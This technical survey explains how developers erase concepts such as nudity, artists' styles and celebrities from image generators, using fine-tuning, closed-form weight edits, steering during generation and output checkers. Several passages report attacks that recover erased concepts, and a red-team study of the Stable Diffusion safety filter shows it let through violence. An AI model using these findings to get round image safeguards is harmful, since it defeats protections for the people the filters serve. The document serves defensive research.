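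The method needs no outside pictures. Kumari and colleagues had ChatGPT write 200 prompts about cats, generated 1,000 pictures from them, and inserted "Grumpy" into the prompts to make the target prompts. Training took about five minutes per concept. A simpler variant, which pairs the target prompts with anchor pictures and applies the ordinary training loss, learned more slowly and worked less well for some characters.

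They erased four characters and four artists' styles with little effect on similar concepts. They also tried to stop the model from reproducing eight memorised images, using as anchors reworded captions that rarely produced the copy. The average share of generated pictures that closely matched the memorised one fell from 60.1% to 0.3%. They measured this with the known captions, though, and adjusted embeddings might still recover the images, as happened after pruning.

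Concept ablation can also target a combination of concepts. Kumari and colleagues erased "kids with guns" by mapping it to "kids", while still training the model on separate pictures of children and of guns. The model then drew only children when prompted with "kids with guns". Its pictures for "guns" alone matched the word less well than before (0.52 instead of 0.60 on a CLIP-based score), so the method did not fully separate the combination from its parts.

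### Running the training backwards

Gradient ascent needs no replacement. The developer takes captioned pictures of the target, which the model can generate itself, and changes the weights to raise the ordinary training loss on them:

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\kappa\,\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}\left\lVert\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(z_t\,|\,c_e)\right\rVert_2^2$$

where κ is the step size. This is cheap, and Kumari and colleagues needed only 50 updates. The trouble is that there are countless ways to be wrong. If the correct noise is (1, 2), then (1, −2) and (90, 40) both raise the error, and most wrong predictions don't lead to any sensible picture. Kumari and colleagues limited how far the loss could rise and penalised changes to the weights, but longer training still turned pictures into noise. Removing the robot R2D2 from *Star Wars* this way also damaged pictures of BB8, another robot from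 the films.

Heng and Soh (2023) also note in *Selective Amnesia* that the training loss only provides a lower bound on how likely the model is to produce a given picture, so lowering the bound doesn't necessarily lower the likelihood. When they tried lowering the bound for zeros in a small generator of handwritten digits, it kept drawing zeros while its other digits got worse.

Task vectors reverse training by subtraction. The developer first fine-tunes a copy of the model on pictures of the target, which gives weights θ_target, and then moves the original weights the opposite way:

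$$\theta=\theta_0-\alpha\,(\theta_{\text{target}}-\theta_0)$$

The method requires one ordinary fine-tuning run. Its formula has no term that preserves other concepts, so the developer has to use trial and error to find a value of α large enough to suppress the target but small enough to leave other concepts intact.

### Limiting which weights change

Selective Amnesia, Heng and Soh's own method, trains the model on substitute pictures for the target and makes it costly to change weights that matter for other concepts. In terms of noise prediction, it minimises

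$$L=\mathbb{E}_{\text{substitute}}\left\lVert\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(z_t\,|\,c_e)\right\rVert_2^2+\lambda\sum_i\frac{F_i}{2}(\theta_i-\theta_{0,i})^2+\mathbb{E}_{\text{other}}\left\lVert\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(z_t\,|\,c_r)\right\rVert_2^2$$

F_i, the Fisher information, measures how sensitive the model's loss is to weight i. The last term, called replay, trains on pictures of other concepts, which the original model generated beforehand. All the data therefore comes from the model, but calculating F_i takes a lot of computation because it covers every generation step for each sample.

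Heng and Soh used Selective Amnesia to map "Brad Pitt" to pictures of "a middle aged man". For faces generated from prompts with his name, a celebrity detector's average probability for Pitt fell from 0.61 to 0.08. ESD-x reached 0.02, but 35% of its pictures had no detectable face, compared with 6% for Selective Amnesia and 10% for the original model. Selective Amnesia was worse than ESD at removing nudity. Most of its failures came from prompts that mentioned artists or figures associated with nudity without mentioning nudity itself.

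SalUn freezes the weights that seem least involved in the target. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *SalUn*, calculated the gradient of the ordinary training loss on pictures of the target and allowed a weight to change only if its gradient was large:

$$m_i=\begin{cases}1&\text{if }\left|\partial L_{\text{target}}/\partial\theta_i\right|\ge\gamma\\0&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

With γ set to the median, half of the weights can change. SalUn then trains those weights so that the model makes the same prediction for the target as for a different concept. It also adds ordinary training on other pictures, so it needs pictures both of the target and of other things. Fan and colleagues timed it on a small image classifier, where it took 2.7 minutes, compared with 43 minutes for retraining from scratch.

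In the original test of SalUn on ten kinds of object, a classifier failed to recognise the erased object in 99.8% of pictures, about the same as for ESD (99.4%), and the other nine kinds had a slightly better FID than with ESD. Fine-tuning a random selection of weights instead produced some noisy pictures. Nudity was much harder to remove without damaging other images. Xiang and colleagues found that SalUn removed it completely in their test with plain prompts, but the FID on 30,000 everyday scenes worsened from 14.0 to 31.1. Good results on nine kinds of object evidently do not guarantee that the rest of the model is intact.

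Forget-Me-Not directly penalises cross-attention between parts of the picture and the target's words, so that the words lose their influence. *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2023) reports that the method's creators gave no training details, so the researchers had to find settings that worked, from 5 steps for styles to 120 passes over the data for people. They also supplied generated reference pictures, such as clothed people for nudity. Li and colleagues needed only three minutes to run the method, but it often fails. Fan and colleagues found that it suppressed the erased object in only 42.5% of pictures, and Xiang and colleagues found that it barely reduced nudity, from 35.6% of test prompts to 33.9%.

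*One-Dimensional Adapter to Rule Them All* (2023) introduced SPM, which leaves every original weight unchanged and adds a very small adapter. In LoRA's terms the adapter has rank 1, so a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix needs only 2,000 new numbers. An anchoring loss protects other concepts during training, and a user can move a finished adapter to another compatible model without retraining. Li and colleagues measured a training time of 75 minutes, despite the adapter's small size. SPM also removes concepts rather weakly. In Xiang and colleagues' test, prompts for Van Gogh still produced his style 42% of the time, compared with 76% for the original model and 2% for ESD, although SPM left the FID unchanged at 14.0. As with a LoRA file, a local user can leave the adapter out.

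### Training on images as well as words

All these methods use words to specify the concept to remove, but people can describe a gun without using any of the words the developer trained on. Two methods from 2026 use images to target the concept more directly.

Li and colleagues' method, TICoE, extends ESD. A language model first writes a bank of varied prompts for the target, such as "gothic church" and "church tower" for "church". At each update, TICoE blends their text embeddings with random weights that add up to one, so that training also covers meanings between the prompts. It then takes one of 200 generated pictures of the target, adds noise, and passes the latent at three sizes through a small transformer, which trains with the U-Net. The result goes into ESD's loss with a strength of 1. Using different sizes should help the model distinguish a target such as a gun from things that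 resemble it.

Pictures can do harm if a method uses them carelessly. Co-Erasing, an earlier method that combined prompts with reference pictures, removed guns well but also ruined most pictures of cameras, which have a similar shape and which people hold in a similar way. Li and colleagues compared the methods using the same bank of gun prompts for all of them:

| Method | Guns with plain prompts | Guns after an automated prompt search | Cameras still drawn |
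|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 2% | 20% | 60% |
| Forget-Me-Not | 16% | 62% | 86% |
| SPM | 14% | 44% | 63% |
| Co-Erasing | 0% | 8% | 30% |
| TICoE | 0% | 2% | 92% |

The original model drew cameras correctly 93% of the time. TICoE took 52 minutes, eight more than ESD. Its results depend heavily on the settings. With 100 reference pictures instead of 200, the model drew cameras correctly only 75% of the time. With a bank of 40 prompts, the automated search succeeded 20% of the time instead of 2%. Li and colleagues compared these settings on guns, the same target as in the table, so other targets may need new tuning.

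VisualErase, Xiang and colleagues' method, uses pairs of pictures. One picture shows the target and the other is an edited copy without it. For Van Gogh, an image editor turned 100 pictures into realistic versions, ten of each, using outlines and depth to keep the scene the same. For Taylor Swift it replaced the face in 50 pictures, and for nudity it painted clothes into 109. The training then adds noise to the first picture and asks for the prediction that leads to the second:

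$$r=\frac{z_t^{\text{source}}-\alpha_t\,z^{\text{edited}}}{\sigma_t}$$

This is the formula used to explain memorisation, with the edited picture replacing the training picture. VisualErase applies the same goal to the predictions with and without the prompt. Its preservation loss keeps the model's predictions for the edited pictures close to the original model's.

Training the model to forget Van Gogh's style took 14.2 minutes on an H100, a fast data-centre processor. The share of prompts that produced the style fell from 76% to 0%, and none of seven attacks brought it back. One of these attacks, TINA+, works backwards from a picture of the target instead of using words, and it recovered the style from ESD's model in 60% of cases. The FID rose only from 14.0 to 14.7. The most successful attack had a success rate of 8% for Taylor Swift and 0.1% for nudity.

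Training the prediction made without a prompt accounts for most of the resistance to TINA+. When Xiang and colleagues trained only the prediction made with the prompt, TINA+ succeeded 66% of the time, compared with 2% when they trained only the one made without it. The choice of layers also mattered. When they used the full loss but trained only the key and value matrices of cross-attention, TINA+ succeeded 46% of the time, which suggests that changing how the model responds to an artist's name leaves much of the style in place.

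These are the strongest results of any method here, but Xiang and colleagues also designed TINA+, and none of the seven attacks retrains the model's weights. After nudity was erased, the model sometimes drew a blurred patch instead of clothes. The method also needs pictures of the target, so a developer cannot use it directly on material that is illegal to possess.

### When erasure fails

The most common failure is that the concept still appears when a prompt refers to it in other words. After Kumari and colleagues had erased Van Gogh, their model still produced *The Starry Night* when a prompt gave its title. The remedy is to train on a wider set of target prompts, and adding the title fixed this case. Training on a description can partly suppress the concept when a prompt names it. When Gandikota and colleagues used ESD-x to erase descriptions such as "Famous Tower in Paris" one at a time,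 the number of Eiffel Towers in 100 pictures whose prompts named it fell from 79 to 38 on average. If the concept also appears in response to prompts that don't refer to it, the developer should train layers outside cross-attention. The developer can also train against prompts found by an automated search.

If pictures turn into noise or show something unrelated, the replacement is the first thing to change. A developer who uses gradient ascent can stop earlier or switch to an anchor, and one who uses ESD can replace reversed guidance with an anchor's prediction. Leaving out replay can have a similar effect. In Heng and Soh's test on a dataset of small pictures, the FID of the classes they wanted to keep was 126 without replay and 9 with it.

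Sometimes the target disappears and similar concepts go with it. With ESD, the developer should then lower the erasing strength:

| Erasing strength η | Reduction in nudity | Loss of accuracy on ordinary objects |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 7% |
| 3 | 88% | 14% |
| 10 | 92% | 34% |

In these tests by Gandikota and colleagues, raising the value from 1 to 10 removed about half of the remaining nudity but did nearly five times as much damage. With other methods, the developer can give the preservation loss more weight or add the affected neighbours to its training pictures. For VisualErase, adding a preservation loss reduced the FID from 22.0 to 14.7 without bringing back Van Gogh's style.

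Training a model to forget a concept more thoroughly can also make it worse at drawing other things. When Li and colleagues trained SPM on the whole bank of gun prompts, the automated search's success rate fell from 60% to 44%, but the share of cameras that the model still drew correctly also fell, from 86% to 63%.

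## Rewriting attention weights by formula

Fine-tuning approaches the desired weights in hundreds of small steps. A developer can instead calculate new key and value matrices for cross-attention directly, in seconds and without any images.

This works because each of these matrices multiplies a token's embedding c. The result, Wc, does not depend on the unfinished picture and stays the same at every step of generation. To make "Van Gogh" act like "art", a developer needs a new matrix that produces the same output for "Van Gogh" as the old one did for "art". Each such requirement is a set of linear equations. Least squares, the method used to fit a straight line to scattered points, finds the matrix that comes closest to meeting all of them.

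### Deriving the edit

Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, introduced the best-known formula, UCE. The developer lists the target embeddings c_i, an anchor embedding c̃_i for each, and embeddings p_j to preserve. If W₀ is the original matrix, the new matrix W should minimise

$$L(W)=\sum_i\left\lVert Wc_i-W_0\tilde c_i\right\rVert_2^2+\sum_j\left\lVert Wp_j-W_0p_j\right\rVert_2^2$$

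The first sum sends each target to its anchor's old output, and the second holds the preserved concepts at their own old outputs. The minimum lies where the derivative with respect to W is zero:

$$\sum_i(Wc_i-W_0\tilde c_i)c_i^{\top}+\sum_j(Wp_j-W_0p_j)p_j^{\top}=0$$

Moving the terms without W to the other side and multiplying by an inverse matrix gives the answer:

$$W=W_0\Bigl(\sum_i\tilde c_ic_i^{\top}+\sum_jp_jp_j^{\top}\Bigr)\Bigl(\sum_ic_ic_i^{\top}+\sum_jp_jp_j^{\top}\Bigr)^{-1}$$

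The inverse exists only if the listed embeddings span the embedding space, which has 768 dimensions in Stable Diffusion 1.4. UCE guarantees this by also preserving each coordinate axis, which adds a multiple of the identity matrix to both brackets. The program then applies the formula to each key and value matrix separately.

### Where collateral damage comes from

Suppose an embedding had only two numbers and W₀ were the identity matrix, so that every embedding came out unchanged. The developer wants the target (1, 0) to give (0, 1) and lists (0.6, 0.8) as a concept to preserve. Without the extra identity term, the formula gives

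$$W=\begin{pmatrix}0.36&0.48\\1.48&0.64\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1.36&0.48\\0.48&0.64\end{pmatrix}^{-1}=\begin{pmatrix}0&0.75\\1&0.25\end{pmatrix}$$

This matrix meets both demands exactly, but it also moves concepts the developer did not list. The edit adds (x₁ − 0.75x₂) × (−1, 1) to every embedding (x₁, x₂). The factor x₁ − 0.75x₂ is 1 for the target and 0 for the preserved concept. For a neighbouring concept at (0.8, 0.6), it is 0.35, so that concept moves to (0.45, 0.95), about a third as far as the target moves. Only multiples of the preserved embedding stay in place. Even the anchor (0, 1) moves, to (0.75, 0.25), unless the developer lists it too.

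Adding the neighbour to the list doesn't fully solve the problem. No 2 by 2 matrix can send all three concepts to their intended outputs, so the formula produces a compromise. The target now goes to (0.07, 0.93), the first preserved concept to (0.76, 0.64) and the neighbour to (0.59, 0.81), and all three miss their intended outputs. Collateral damage can therefore affect listed concepts whose intended outputs conflict, as well as unlisted concepts. Real embeddings have far more dimensions, but a list of hundreds of artists can use up many of them.

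### From TIME to UCE

*Editing Implicit Assumptions in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Orgad, Kawar and Belinkov, 2023) presented UCE's forerunner, TIME, as a way to change what a model assumes, for instance that roses are red. TIME maps "a pack of roses" to the outputs for "a pack of blue roses". It has no list of concepts to preserve. In place of the second sum in UCE's objective, it uses λ‖W − W₀‖², which discourages changes in all directions equally. With the paper's λ of 0.1, the concept at (0.6, 0.8) in the example would move to (0.05, 1.35).

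TIME took 0.4 seconds on a consumer graphics card and changed 2.2% of the model's weights. In a test of 104 edits, 88% of pictures from the edited prompts showed the new attribute. But the edits also affected similar prompts that should not have changed, such as "a cat" after an edit that made dogs green. The share of correct pictures for these prompts fell from 90% to 68%.

UCE's list of concepts to preserve reduces this damage if it is long enough. When Gandikota and colleagues erased 10 artists, preserving at least 500 others left almost no interference with 100 other artists on neither list. They then erased increasing numbers of artists from a set of 1,000 while preserving the rest. With up to 100 artists erased, the FID on everyday scenes stayed close to the original model's (15.1 compared with 14.5). With 500 erased, it reached 72.4, and the images matched their prompts much less well.

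A preservation list may matter less for erasing a single, distinctive object. Gandikota and colleagues erased ten kinds of object, including French horns and golf balls, one at a time and without a list. A classifier's accuracy on the erased object fell from 78.2% to 2.6%, and its accuracy on the other nine rose slightly. With ESD-u, accuracy fell from 78.2% to 12.6% on the erased object and to 63.2% on the other nine.

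Not every later test has matched the original results. In *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found golf balls in 56% of pictures after a UCE edit, compared with 0.8% in the original test. Different anchors or preservation lists might explain the gap. Either way, a developer should check each edit, which is easy when an edit takes seconds.

### RECE: erasing the embeddings that still work

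An edited matrix can often still produce the target's old output from a different embedding. In the two-number example, (1, 0) no longer gives (1, 0), but the embedding (−0.33, 1.33) does.

Gong, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Reliable and Efficient Concept Erasure of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, used this weakness to improve UCE. Their method, RECE, looks for an embedding c′ that leads the edited matrices W_k to outputs as close as possible to those the original matrices W₀,k gave for the target c. This is another least-squares problem with a direct solution:

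$$c'=\Bigl(\lambda I+\sum_kW_k^{\top}W_k\Bigr)^{-1}\Bigl(\sum_kW_k^{\top}W_{0,k}\Bigr)c$$

RECE then erases c′ with the UCE formula, calculates a new c′ from the result and repeats. The term λI keeps c′ small, because erasing a large embedding badly damaged unrelated pictures. When erasing nudity, Gong and colleagues stopped after three rounds, when the next embedding no longer produced nude images.

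RECE took 3.4 seconds in total, compared with 1.2 seconds for UCE and 62 minutes for ESD on the same type of graphics card. On the I2P prompts, the number of exposed body parts fell from 646 with the original model to 186 with UCE and 66 with RECE. Fine-tuning with ESD-u left 121, so a formula can remove more nudity than fine-tuning. RECE's pictures of everyday scenes stayed closer to the original model's than ESD-u's did, though not as close as UCE's.

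RECE removed male nudity less effectively than female nudity, reducing the number of male body parts from 56 to 10 and female ones from 204 to 8. When Gong and colleagues prompted the original model with the word "nudity", it drew almost only women, so an embedding that starts from this word misses part of the concept. Deliberate attacks also remained effective against both methods. UnlearnDiff, an automated prompt search with access to the weights, succeeded in 65% of attempts against RECE and 80% against UCE.

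### MACE: a hundred celebrities

Erasing a name's own embedding leaves traces of it elsewhere, because the text encoder mixes information between the words of a prompt. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *MACE*, showed that a model could still draw a puppy after they had replaced the embedding of "puppy" with that of the token marking the end of the prompt. MACE combines formulas with fine-tuning to deal with both the traces and the name, in three stages:

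- A least-squares edit changes the words around the target. In "a photo of an airplane", for example, "photo" receives the keys and values it would have in a prompt about the sky. The edit leaves "airplane" itself alone.
- A separate LoRA for each target then weakens the attention that the relevant part of the picture pays to the target's own words. It trains for 50 steps on eight generated pictures, mostly at the later steps of generation, when a vague face becomes a particular person. This protects other people with the same first name.
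- A final least-squares problem merges all the LoRAs into one set of matrices that reproduces each LoRA's output for its own target. The adapters are then part of the weights, so a local user can't simply leave them out.

For their main experiment, Lu and colleagues chose 200 celebrities whom a face-recognition program identified in more than 99% of the portraits Stable Diffusion 1.4 made of them. They assigned 100 to be erased, including Bill Clinton, and kept the other 100, including Bill Murray, for comparison. They then erased 1, 5, 10 or all 100 of the first group.

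After MACE had erased 100 people, the program recognised them in 4.3% of pictures, down from 96.5% with the original model. It recognised the people to keep in 84.6%, down from 93.9%. Both the LoRAs and the merging formula were necessary. With only the first stage, the program still recognised the erased people in 67.8% of pictures. Averaging the LoRAs, without the emphasis on later steps, removed the erased people almost completely but reduced recognition of the people to keep to 32.2%.

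### SPEED: leaving preserved concepts exactly where they were

MACE takes about half an hour to remove 100 people, and most of that time goes into avoiding damage that a simple formula would cause. In *SPEED*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) avoid much of this damage without training. They prove that some error always remains with UCE, which only penalises changes to the preserved concepts. SPEED prevents these changes by restricting the edit to the null space, the set of directions at right angles to every preserved embedding, so the edit has no effect on those embeddings.

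Every concept added to the list can use up a free direction. In the two-number example, preserving (0.6, 0.8) leaves one free direction, and the best edit is the same as UCE's. Preserving (0.8, 0.6) as well leaves none, so nothing can change. With 768 dimensions, it takes a long and varied list to have the same effect. An earlier null-space method dealt with this by treating nearly free directions as free, which again damaged the preserved concepts.

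SPEED instead keeps the list of protected concepts short. It calculates how far an unrestricted edit would move each concept and drops those that would move less than average. It then adds slight variations of the remaining concepts, to protect similar ones, and keeps the outputs unchanged for the empty prompt and for the token that begins every prompt. When Li and colleagues erased Van Gogh's style, these measures lowered the average FID from 50.4 to 29.4, comparing pictures in other artists' styles before and after the edit. Dropping the less affected concepts contributed about half of this improvement.

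Li and colleagues repeated the celebrity experiment with several methods in 2025, and Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models*, did so again the following year. Sun and colleagues added their own method, OCE, which rotates each matrix instead of adding to it. This preserves the lengths of the weight vectors and the angles between them, which they consider important for picture quality. The table gives the share of pictures in which the program recognised the person after the erasure of 100 people:

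| Method | Time | Erased people, 2025 | Other people, 2025 | Erased people, 2026 | Other people, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 90% | 90% | 99% | 98% |
| UCE | 2 seconds | 0% | 21% | 59% | 77% |
| RECE | 11 seconds | 2% | 24% | 0% | 22% |
| MACE | 29 minutes | 5% | 80% | 8% | 92% |
| SPEED | 5 seconds | 6% | 86% | 5% | 93% |
| OCE | 4 seconds | not tested | not tested | 3% | 94% |

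All the times except OCE's come from the 2025 test. Sun and colleagues point out that SPEED's time excludes the preparation of its list. UCE ruined nearly all portraits in the 2025 test but left most of the targets recognisable in the 2026 test, possibly because the researchers balanced erasure and preservation differently. In both tests, it failed to erase 100 people while preserving the others.

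### Double projections

Zhang and colleagues' April 2026 method also keeps the preserved concepts fixed. They prove that under UCE a preserved concept must move whenever it overlaps with the target, after accounting for everything else on the list. In the example with three demands, the neighbour moves 22% as far as the target even though it is on the list.

Their method uses two projections. The optional first one chooses the anchor. The developer names several safe concepts, and the method takes the combination of their embeddings that lies closest to the target. A closer anchor requires a smaller change to the weights. The second projection limits the change to the null space. If the columns of U are the free directions and x = Uᵀc is the part of the target that lies along them, the edit for one target is

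$$W=W_0+\frac{W_0(\tilde c-c)\,x^{\top}U^{\top}}{\lVert x\rVert_2^2}$$

Zhang and colleagues tested this on the same ten kinds of object as UCE. On average, a classifier still recognised the erased object in 0.8% of pictures, compared with 7.8% for UCE and 7.2% for ESD. Its accuracy on the other nine fell by 2.4 percentage points, compared with 6.7 for UCE and 19.5 for ESD. For five painters' styles, the advantage over UCE was smaller. The erased style still appeared in 11.7% of pictures, compared with 14.5% for UCE, and the loss for other styles was 0.5 points, compared with 1.1 for UCE. The edit takes a few seconds.

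Some damage remains even though the preserved embeddings do not change. A word's embedding depends on its position in the prompt and the words around it, so "church" in a real prompt differs slightly from the "church" on the list. Concepts the developer did not list have no guarantee of being preserved.

### When to use a formula

A formula is better when a developer must remove many things that users ask for by name, such as artists, celebrities or cartoon characters. Fine-tuning one concept after another takes longer, and the damage accumulates. In the test by Sun and colleagues, ESD needed 30 minutes to remove 100 celebrities and left only 24% of the portraits of other people recognisable. *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* describes EMCID, which combines a formula with some training and handles more than 1,000 edits at once. If the list changes,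 the developer can make a new model from the original weights within seconds. Formulas such as UCE and SPEED also need only text, which is useful when pictures of the target are illegal to possess.

Larger models are harder to edit this way. Novello and Tonello (2026), in *Empty SPACE*, attribute this to the size of the key and value matrices, which contain 19 million weights in Stable Diffusion 1.5 but 340 million in its larger successor SDXL. When UCE was used to erase Van Gogh's style from SDXL, a classifier still recognised the style in 86% of pictures. The figure was 92% for SPEED and 76% for concept ablation, which uses fine-tuning. Novello and Tonello's own method, SPACE, sets most of the weights in these matrices to zero while it erases, and lowered the figure to 72%. But it also reduced recognition of Picasso's style, which it was not meant to erase, from 100% to 58%.

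Fine-tuning more of the network is worth the extra time when the target tends to appear without being named, or when users may try to recover it. UCE leaves the layers that form the picture unchanged, and researchers have recovered concepts from models edited with it. Formulas also need adapting for newer generators such as FLUX, which have no separate cross-attention layers.

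## Steering and filtering while images are generated

The methods so far all change the model's weights. A developer can instead change the program that runs the model. This doesn't require retraining the model, so a change can take effect the same day.

### Negative prompts and Safe Latent Diffusion

Classifier-free guidance pushes the picture away from the prediction for an empty prompt. A negative prompt replaces the empty prompt with a description c_S of what the picture should not show:

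$$\tilde\epsilon=\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c_S)+s\,\bigl(\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c)-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c_S)\bigr)$$

Using a negative prompt requires no extra computation, because the program still makes two predictions per step. But it also changes parts of the picture unrelated to the target. And if a service fills the negative prompt with "nudity", users can no longer enter their own.

Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Latent Diffusion*, kept the empty prompt and added a third prediction for the unwanted concept. Their method, SLD, subtracts a correction γ from the usual guidance:

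$$\tilde\epsilon=\epsilon_\theta(z_t,\varnothing)+s\,\bigl[\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c)-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,\varnothing)-\gamma\bigr],\qquad \gamma_i=\mu_i\,\bigl[\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c_S)-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,\varnothing)\bigr]_i$$

The factor μ_i decides how strongly to correct each number i in the grid. It depends on the difference d between the prediction for the user's prompt and the one for the unwanted concept:

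$$\mu_i=\begin{cases}\min(1,\;s_S\,|d_i|)&\text{if }d_i<\lambda\\0&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}\qquad d=\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c)-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c_S)$$

(The published formula has "max" in place of "min", but the accompanying text describes a factor that cannot exceed 1.)

Suppose the prediction is (1, 0) without a prompt, (3, 2) for the user's prompt and (2, 3) for the unwanted concept. Ordinary guidance with a scale of 7.5 gives (16, 15). The difference d between the prompt and concept predictions is (1, −1). Only its second number is below the threshold λ of 0.01, so SLD leaves the first number of the guided prediction unchanged and fully corrects the second, giving (16, −7.5). A negative prompt changes both numbers, giving (9.5, −4.5).

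Raising λ makes SLD correct more of the numbers. The strength s_S sets the smallest difference that gets the full correction, for example 0.001 at a strength of 1,000. SLD makes no corrections during a number of warm-up steps at the start, so that the layout of the picture can form first. A momentum term strengthens corrections that keep pointing the same way.

Schramowski and colleagues generated ten pictures for each I2P prompt with Stable Diffusion 1.4. As the unwanted concept they used a single list of about 20 terms, from "hate" and "nudity" to "weapons" and "cruelty". Two classifiers then judged the pictures:

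| Setting | Warm-up steps | Strength | Threshold | Inappropriate pictures | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | – | – | – | 39% | 14.4 |
| Negative prompt | – | – | – | 18% | not reported |
| SLD, weak | 15 | 200 | 0 | 29% | 15.8 |
| SLD, medium | 10 | 1,000 | 0.01 | 19% | 16.9 |
| SLD, strong | 7 | 2,000 | 0.025 | 13% | 18.3 |
| SLD, maximum | 0 | 5,000 | 1 | 9% | 18.8 |

The classifiers' false-alarm rate was also about 9%, so the maximum setting may have removed nearly everything they could reliably detect. At that setting, though, SLD often changed pictures as much as a negative prompt did. The weak setting could leave nudity in oil paintings untouched, the medium setting tended to add a bikini, and the stronger settings tended to add something closer to a dress.

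The FID got worse with every increase in strength. Schramowski and colleagues argue that quality did not suffer, because people rated about 63% of SLD's pictures as good as or better than the original model's. This figure includes ties, so it does not show that people preferred SLD's pictures.

SLD also reduced a bias that the model had learned from web data. For the prompt "japanese body", the original model drew explicit nudes more than 75% of the time, compared with an average of 35% across 50 countries. With SLD's strong setting, these rates fell to 12% and 9%.

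SLD can only steer away from things the model recognises, so Schramowski and colleagues advise against removing all inappropriate pictures from the training data. However, combining SLD with Stable Diffusion 2.0, whose training data Stability AI had filtered, produced fewer nudes than either SLD or filtering alone.

*Differential Vector Erasure* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) uses a different test for when to intervene in FLUX, which predicts a direction of travel instead of noise. The method takes the direction from the target to an anchor and measures how far the model's prediction for the user's prompt points along it. A clearly negative score means the picture is heading towards the target. With the paper's settings, the method makes no correction at a score of −10, but at −20 it applies a push of 15 towards the anchor, which raises the score to −5. The extra predictions slow generation,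 but a developer can average the directions over sample prompts in advance and reuse them.

### Editing embeddings and activations

SAFREE intervenes earlier, in the text embedding. According to Xiahou, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Acupuncturist*, it projects the embeddings of harmful tokens so that they are at right angles to the unwanted concept. For a concept with a single direction u of length 1, this means

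$$c'=c-(c\cdot u)\,u$$

If the concept direction u is (1, 0), a token at (0.6, 0.8) becomes (0, 0.8). This removes the part that points towards the concept before the token reaches the U-Net, and keeps any meaning that lies in other directions. SPEED uses similar geometry to edit the weights, but SAFREE applies it to each prompt separately. Because SAFREE removes only the directions that the developer included, a prompt can still produce the target through another direction.

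SAeUron works inside the U-Net, on the activations, the numbers that pass from one layer to the next. A single activation often contributes to many unrelated concepts, so setting it to zero would damage all of them. SAeUron therefore uses a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a list of activations x as a longer list of features f, most of them zero, and then rebuilds x from the features:

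$$f=\sigma\bigl(W_{\text{enc}}(x-b_{\text{pre}})+b_{\text{act}}\bigr),\qquad \hat x=W_{\text{dec}}f+b_{\text{pre}}$$

Because only a few features are active at once, many of them correspond to something recognisable, such as nakedness or a cartoon style. A developer finds the features for a target by running prompts with and without it and comparing each feature's share of the total activity. The program can then suppress those features during generation and pass the rebuilt activations to the next layer.

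How cleanly this works depends on the target. Xiahou and colleagues suppressed one feature in one cross-attention block of SDXL-Turbo, a fast version of SDXL that needs one to four steps, and this removed nudity from its pictures. They could not remove churches by suppressing any one of the five most active features. Suppressing several features at once is more thorough, but too much suppression distorts the picture.

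These corrections also take time on every picture. On SDXL-Turbo, Xiahou and colleagues found that generation took 14% longer with SAFREE, 73% longer with SAeUron and 126% longer with TraSCE, another method that steers during generation. At $4 an hour for a processor, the extra time adds $110 to $960 per million pictures. Erasing a concept from the weights is done once and does not slow generation.

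### The original Stable Diffusion safety checker

An output checker examines only the finished image. In *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022) reverse-engineered the checker supplied with Stable Diffusion 1.4, because its developers had published the code without documentation.

CLIP's image encoder first turns the finished picture into an embedding e. CLIP learned to give pictures and matching descriptions similar embeddings, so a nude picture should have an embedding close to that of the word "nudity". The checker compares e with 17 stored concept embeddings v_k and blacks out the picture if any similarity exceeds that concept's threshold:

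$$\frac{e\cdot v_k}{\lVert e\rVert\,\lVert v_k\rVert}>\tau_k$$

Three more embeddings represent "special care" concepts. If the picture is close to one of them, the checker lowers all 17 thresholds. For example, a picture that scores 0.19 normally passes a threshold of 0.20, but the checker blocks it if the threshold has dropped to 0.18.

The developers had released only the embeddings of these concepts, not the words. Rando and colleagues computed CLIP embeddings for a long list of candidate words and looked for matches, as one might guess a password from its hash. They recovered 15 of the 17 concepts exactly and came very close on the other two. All 17 concerned nudity or sex, and the three special-care concepts described children.

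The checker therefore had no concept for violence or gore. Rando and colleagues generated pictures of people being killed without triggering it. Violent pictures of children passed too, because the special-care concepts lowered the thresholds only for sexual content. The checker also placed no limits on realistic pictures of public figures and missed some of the sexual pictures it was supposed to block.

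The checker also blocked some harmless pictures. When the prompt asked for a photograph of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, it blocked 8 of 15 pictures. It blocked none when the researchers replaced his name with "Joe Biden", "Penelope Cruz", "a man" or "a woman". CLIP evidently places pictures of Trump close to one of the sexual concepts, an association that reading the code would not reveal.

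The developers told Rando and colleagues that they had hidden the words to avoid exposing users to explicit content. But as a result, a company building a product on the model could not tell that it needed a separate check for violence. Developers of newer tools disclose more about their categories. For example, OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) describes a free checker for text and images that returns a separate flag and score for each category.

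### Layers in a hosted service

Companies that run a generator on their own servers combine several checks. OpenAI (2025) described two for GPT-4o's image generation: the chat model could refuse a request, and classifiers could then block the prompt before the generator started. In ChatGPT Images 2.0, OpenAI's 2026 generator, a classifier first screens the request. A "safety reasoning model" trained on the content policy then checks the text and any uploaded pictures, and checks the output before the user sees it.

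Checking the prompt alone would not be enough to prevent inappropriate images. Only 1.5% of the I2P prompts counted as toxic on a standard text measure, but Stable Diffusion produced inappropriate images 39% of the time across the whole set.

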